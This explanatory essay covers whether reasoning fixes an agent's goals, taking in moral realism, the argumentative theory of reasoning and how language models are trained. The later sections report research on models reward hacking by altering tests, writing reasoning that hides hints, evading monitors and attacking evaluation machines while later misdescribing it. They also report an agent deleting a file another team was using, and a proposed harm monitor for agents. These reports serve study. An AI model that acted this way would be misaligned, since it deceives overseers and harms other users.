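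A critic found the set-up contrived, since real officials know roughly when they were hired and do not all think alike. He added that false theorems are easier to detect than most frauds, so mathematicians have less to fear from one another's dishonesty. If this fear were what kept them honest, there should be more fraud in mathematics than elsewhere, but there seems to be less. In any case, Taylor's official is honest because she wants to know the balance, which gives her a reason to behave morally but not a moral goal. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* similarly argues that Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is a strong argument about final goals but a weak one about how a system pursues them. A machine that needed people's help might have to keep its promises, whatever its final goal.

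After writing her argument, Taylor discovered that it resembled one by the philosopher Terence Cuneo. In *The Normative Web* (2007), Cuneo argued that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either. But there are epistemic facts, such as the fact that someone who has seen Mara in Lisbon has reason to believe that she is in Portugal. So there are moral facts.

Cuneo supports the first premise by arguing that epistemic facts share the features that make people suspicious of moral facts. Moral facts seem to give people reasons regardless of what they want, which can look mysterious. But Kelly also seemed to have a reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, even though nothing he wanted depended on it. The second premise is hard to deny because someone who says that there are no epistemic facts cannot also say that we have reason to believe him.

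An instrumentalist will reject the analogy, because one can accept ordinary facts about what leads to true beliefs without accepting any categorical duties. Hanson's view also counts against it, since she thinks people can escape epistemic norms in a way they cannot escape moral ones. The analogy is therefore no stronger than the case for categorical epistemic norms, and perhaps weaker.

Even if Cuneo is right, it does not follow that an intelligent machine would be moral. Häggström explains that this would take three things: there must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any agent that has learned them must act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Cuneo's argument would establish only that there are such truths.

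Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* focuses on whether moral knowledge would move a machine to act. He allows that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, might be better than any philosopher at working out what is right. Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. But the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and a machine could write excellent papers on ethics without caring about their conclusions.

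*Moral internalists* seem to disagree, since they hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. About 41 per cent leaned towards internalism and 45 per cent towards its denial. Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not make a machine moral, because it is a claim about which judgments to call moral judgments. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make the machine any less dangerous.

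According to Dung, a successful objection to orthogonality would have to show that a system needs particular final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. He leaves open whether this is true of the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have, and evidence from trained AI systems bears on that question. An argument about what counts as reasoning is not enough. If O'Neill is right that reasoning involves respect for other reasoners, a machine without that respect would not be a full reasoner, but it might still predict other people's objections perfectly and plan around them.

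## What people and AI systems reason towards in practice

Whether reasoning well leads anyone to want particular things is partly an empirical question. Psychologists have tested what guides people when they reason, and AI researchers have measured what language models use their reasoning for. Most of the results are about function, meaning what natural selection or training has shaped reasoning to do. But something can have a function without aiming at anything, as in Vermaire's example of the gallbladder, so these results alone don't show what a reasoner wants.

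### Reasoning as preparation for an argument

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that convince other people and to evaluate other people's arguments. They reject the common view that reasoning evolved to help individuals learn more and make better decisions. They later added that people also reason to justify themselves.

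They define function much as Simion does, but they use "reasoning" more narrowly than most philosophers in this debate. When Mara hears the forecast and expects rain, she makes what they call an inference, which can be quick and unconscious. She reasons, in their sense, only if she also considers the forecast as a reason to expect rain. They think the function of inference is to add to and correct a creature's information. So even if they are right about reasoning, the simple step from "Lisbon" to "Portugal" may still have a function connected with truth.

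Their account of how reasoning evolved starts from the risk that speakers will mislead their listeners. Listeners protect themselves by considering who is speaking and whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker they do not fully trust can still persuade them by starting from claims they accept and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. If reasoning evolved for this purpose, people should be one-sided when they produce arguments and more careful when they evaluate someone else's, and they should reason best in a debate.

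### Four cards

Much of the evidence comes from the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants pick the cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people pick E and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

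In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to college students. Only about 10 per cent of those working alone got it right. Others worked in groups of five or six. About 70 per cent of the groups that discussed the task from the start found the answer, as did about 80 per cent of those whose members tried it alone first. Maciejovsky and Budescu found a smaller improvement in 2007, from 9 to 50 per cent.

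Mercier and Sperber point out that, according to the transcripts, most of the students changed their minds only once they were convinced that their first answer was wrong, which suggests they weren't simply copying whoever seemed cleverest. Cleverness would also have been a poor guide, since general intelligence correlates at only 0.33 with success on this task. Greater effort doesn't seem to explain why groups do better either. People usually put less effort into group work, and paying them to solve such problems makes little difference.

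### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested whether people judge an argument differently when they don't know it is theirs. In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five logic problems, choosing from five possible answers and explaining each choice. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and an explanation that supposedly came from another participant. For one problem, this answer and explanation were actually their own, and the researchers told them they had originally given a different answer.

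About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers but only 41 per cent of those for right ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, began by asking for a quick answer. Participants then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds, before going through the same switch. The results for those who did not notice it were as follows:

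| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the quick answer while writing an argument for it | 20% | 24% |
| Rejected the argument when it seemed to be someone else's | 69% | 43% |

Participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they evaluated their own argument as a stranger's, but writing the argument had not helped them do this. This fits Mercier and Sperber's predictions well. But the people who noticed the switch had more often been right to begin with, so the results describe the weaker reasoners. The switch also made participants think they disagreed with the argument, because they believed they had given another answer. Trouche and colleagues note that people check any argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion, so disagreement may matter more than who wrote the argument.

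### Persuading people who care about truth

When groups work on the Wason selection task, a student who argues for turning over the E and the 7 persuades her group because the others can see that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule that cards with a vowel have an even number on the other side. Critics of Mercier and Sperber argue from this that people evaluate arguments by standards connected with truth. Some conclude that the function of reasoning is to find the truth, but that it evolved to do so in groups.

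Mercier and Sperber (2019) accept part of this. They think people who make the same effort should judge an argument the same way no matter who offers it, so a scoundrel's proof should convince as well as anyone else's. The remaining dispute is partly about which of two connected effects to call the main function. The two are connected because arguments persuade wary listeners only if they seem to support their conclusions, and listeners would gain nothing from arguments if this appearance were usually false.

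Persuasion can also lead people away from the truth. Mercier and Sperber note that when people who already agree discuss a question, they give one another more arguments for the view they share. Nobody challenges these arguments, and the group becomes more confident.

Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that Mercier and Sperber have not adequately argued that people gain an evolutionary advantage by getting others to share their existing beliefs. If a hunter is wrong about where the deer are, convincing his companions will leave them all hungry. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, grants that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks it later took on the function of supporting reflective thought and important decisions.

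Whichever account is right, it does not determine what a particular person is trying to do. A student who defends E and 4 may sincerely want the right answer, even if her ability to argue evolved because it helped her ancestors persuade people. Another student may only want to win the argument, but the right cards are E and 7 for both of them.

### What training selects for

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, did not evolve, but training gives them functions. It has two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to each word that could come next (strictly, each word or part of a word), and training adjusts it to reduce the penalty

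−Σₜ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the word that actually appears at position t. The penalty is small if the model gave high probabilities to the words that people in fact wrote.

Suppose that many forum posts contain the words "Mara is in Portugal, so she must be in", and that the next word is "Lisbon" in 30 per cent of them and "Europe" in the rest. The model gets the lowest average penalty, about 0.88, by giving "Lisbon" a probability of 0.3. If it gave "Lisbon" only 0.01 because the inference is bad, its average penalty would be about 2.00. Like the Brier score, this penalty is strictly proper, but it measures how accurately the model predicts what people write, so the facts about Mara matter only because they often help to predict what people will write about her.

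The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a program. An automated check scores the results, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. As *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* explains, developers need automated checks because people cannot grade every attempt, but these checks often differ from an expert's judgment.

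If the check covers only the final answer, a model that reaches the right answer through a fallacy scores as well as one that reasons validly. If the check runs tests on a program, the model may score just as well by altering the tests as by fixing the program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models from several developers that raised their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code.

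A model may therefore have two functions that can conflict. Its developers designed it to repair programs, but reinforcement learning selected it for passing tests. The two usually coincide, because careful reasoning is a good way to pass a well-made test. When they conflict, it is an open question whether the model has an aim of its own. If it alters a test because it represents this as a way to get a high score, it meets Vermaire's condition for having an aim. But training might instead have left it with only a habit of altering tests.

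### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. This text may not show what a model is trying to do, because the model might reach its answer in some other way and write a justification for it, much as Trouche's participants defended their first guesses.

Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did 39 per cent of the time. So in most cases the written reasoning left out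 something that had affected the answer.

A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues distinguished reasoning that only rationalises an answer from reasoning a model needs to compute it. When they made the hidden task hard enough to require written steps, those steps were much more likely to reveal what the model was doing. Written reasoning can therefore determine an answer, but we cannot assume it always does.

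The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more recent evidence from hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system, within rules about what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine it was running on. When AISI asked about these attempts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

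Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. This was not always concealment, because Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

### Similar skills put to different uses

If competence at reasoning fixed what a system used it for, highly competent models should behave in much the same way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates for some of the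 models were:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, but Faisal reports that its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

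Some of the strongest models have the lowest cheating rates, but the models in the table differ in both training and competence, so their rates cannot show whether better reasoning reduces cheating. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its own tests, and concluded that how developers train a model has a large effect. Comparing the same model in different situations is more informative.

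Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports an experiment of this kind with 22 models and 23 hacking tasks. Each model tried each task under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 attempts. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 per cent under the ordinary instructions to 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean failure. In four models, however, instructions against cheating made it more common. One model did not cheat even under the ordinary instructions, so the paper's title is slightly exaggerated. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, similarly found that the lowest rate among 13 models was 0 per cent.

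Examples influence agents even more than instructions do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and have the result accepted. When they moved to a new problem with no examples to copy, 70 per cent of those that had seen the teammate's accepted work cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no earlier work.

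An agent that sees an accepted cheat may learn a trick it would not have found alone, or conclude that the trick is allowed. So its beliefs about the task might have changed while its goals stayed the same. But believing that the cheat was allowed cannot fully explain the copying, because most agents also copied a cheat that Vaid had labelled as rejected.

A constitutive-aim theorist can accept all these results. An agent that alters a test has to get many things right, such as where the test is and what change will make the program pass. It may reason about them as carefully as an agent that repairs the program. Even if both agents aim at truth at every step, that aim does not determine whether an agent will alter the test or repair the program.

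### Checking proofs without wanting them

A proof checker applies truth-preserving rules and does little else. In Lean, one of the most widely used, a proof is a piece of code, and a small core program checks that every step follows the rules. Lean treats a proof of "if p then q" as a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. For example, a proof of "if Mara is in Lisbon, she is in Portugal" is a function that accepts only proofs that she is in Lisbon and returns proofs that she is in Portugal. Lean reports an error if the function is given a proof that she is in Portugal instead.

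Lean's designers gave it the function of checking proofs, but it does not want the proofs to succeed or care what they are for. People have to supply the goal, as in Taylor's exchange about theorem provers. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model worked from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given it, mostly with a single prompt for each.

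The Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. A checker can establish that such a proof follows from its axioms and definitions, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Otherwise, a valid proof may not answer their question. For example, if someone defined "prime" so badly that no number counted as prime, Lean would accept a proof that all primes are even, because there would be no counterexample.

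Step 2 conflates people's purposes in using rules with whether a proof step follows those rules. Mathematicians' purposes explain why they built Lean and why they give it one statement to check rather than another. But once they have fixed the rules, whether a proof step follows them doesn't depend on what anyone wants from the result.

### A scientist that does not act

Lean cannot discover much about the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called *Scientist AI* that could do so without having goals. They worry that predicting human text teaches a model to imitate people, including their wish to survive and their readiness to deceive, and that reinforcement learning can teach it to please people instead of telling them the truth. Scientist AI is meant to explain what it observes without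 imitating or pleasing anyone.

The proposal has two parts. A *world model* produces theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions. If D is the data and T is a theory, then

P(answer | question, D) = Σ_T P(answer | question, T) × P(T | D).

Suppose someone has written online that Mara is in Lisbon. A text predictor learns that people write such things, whereas Scientist AI would estimate the probabilities of different explanations for why this person wrote it. Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the writer saw her there and a 0.2 probability that he guessed, and that a guess has a 0.3 probability of being right. The probability that she is in Lisbon is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. This calculation resembles the part of AIXI that makes predictions, without the part that chooses actions.

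Bengio and colleagues suggest that scientists could use Scientist AI in their research, and that it could also restrain AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate was above a limit people had set. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea.

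One objection is that useful inquiry requires choosing what to find out. Friedman's example of the water bottle suggests this, since nobody could learn everything about a desk. A scientist with a limited budget has to choose between experiments. A system that made such choices for itself would resemble Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which has a goal.

Scientist AI could estimate how much each experiment is likely to reveal and leave people to choose which to run. If two theories are equally probable, an experiment certain to show which one is right is worth 1 bit of information, and an experiment for which both theories predict the same result is worth 0. These figures are also predictions, and the system can calculate them without preferring either experiment. This is a good answer as long as people really do choose. If a laboratory automatically ran whichever experiment had the highest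 figure, the laboratory and the system together would behave much like an agent that seeks knowledge.

Giving people control over what the system computes is harder. Unlike AIXI, a real machine has to decide which theories to spend time on, and it would make far too many of these decisions for anyone to approve each one. Its designers could give it a fixed rule, such as spending the most time on the theories that seem most probable, and following that rule would be a function. But a more capable system might represent some calculations as better means than others to an accurate answer, and choose them for that reason. By Vermaire's test it would then have an aim, though perhaps only to answer the question someone had asked.
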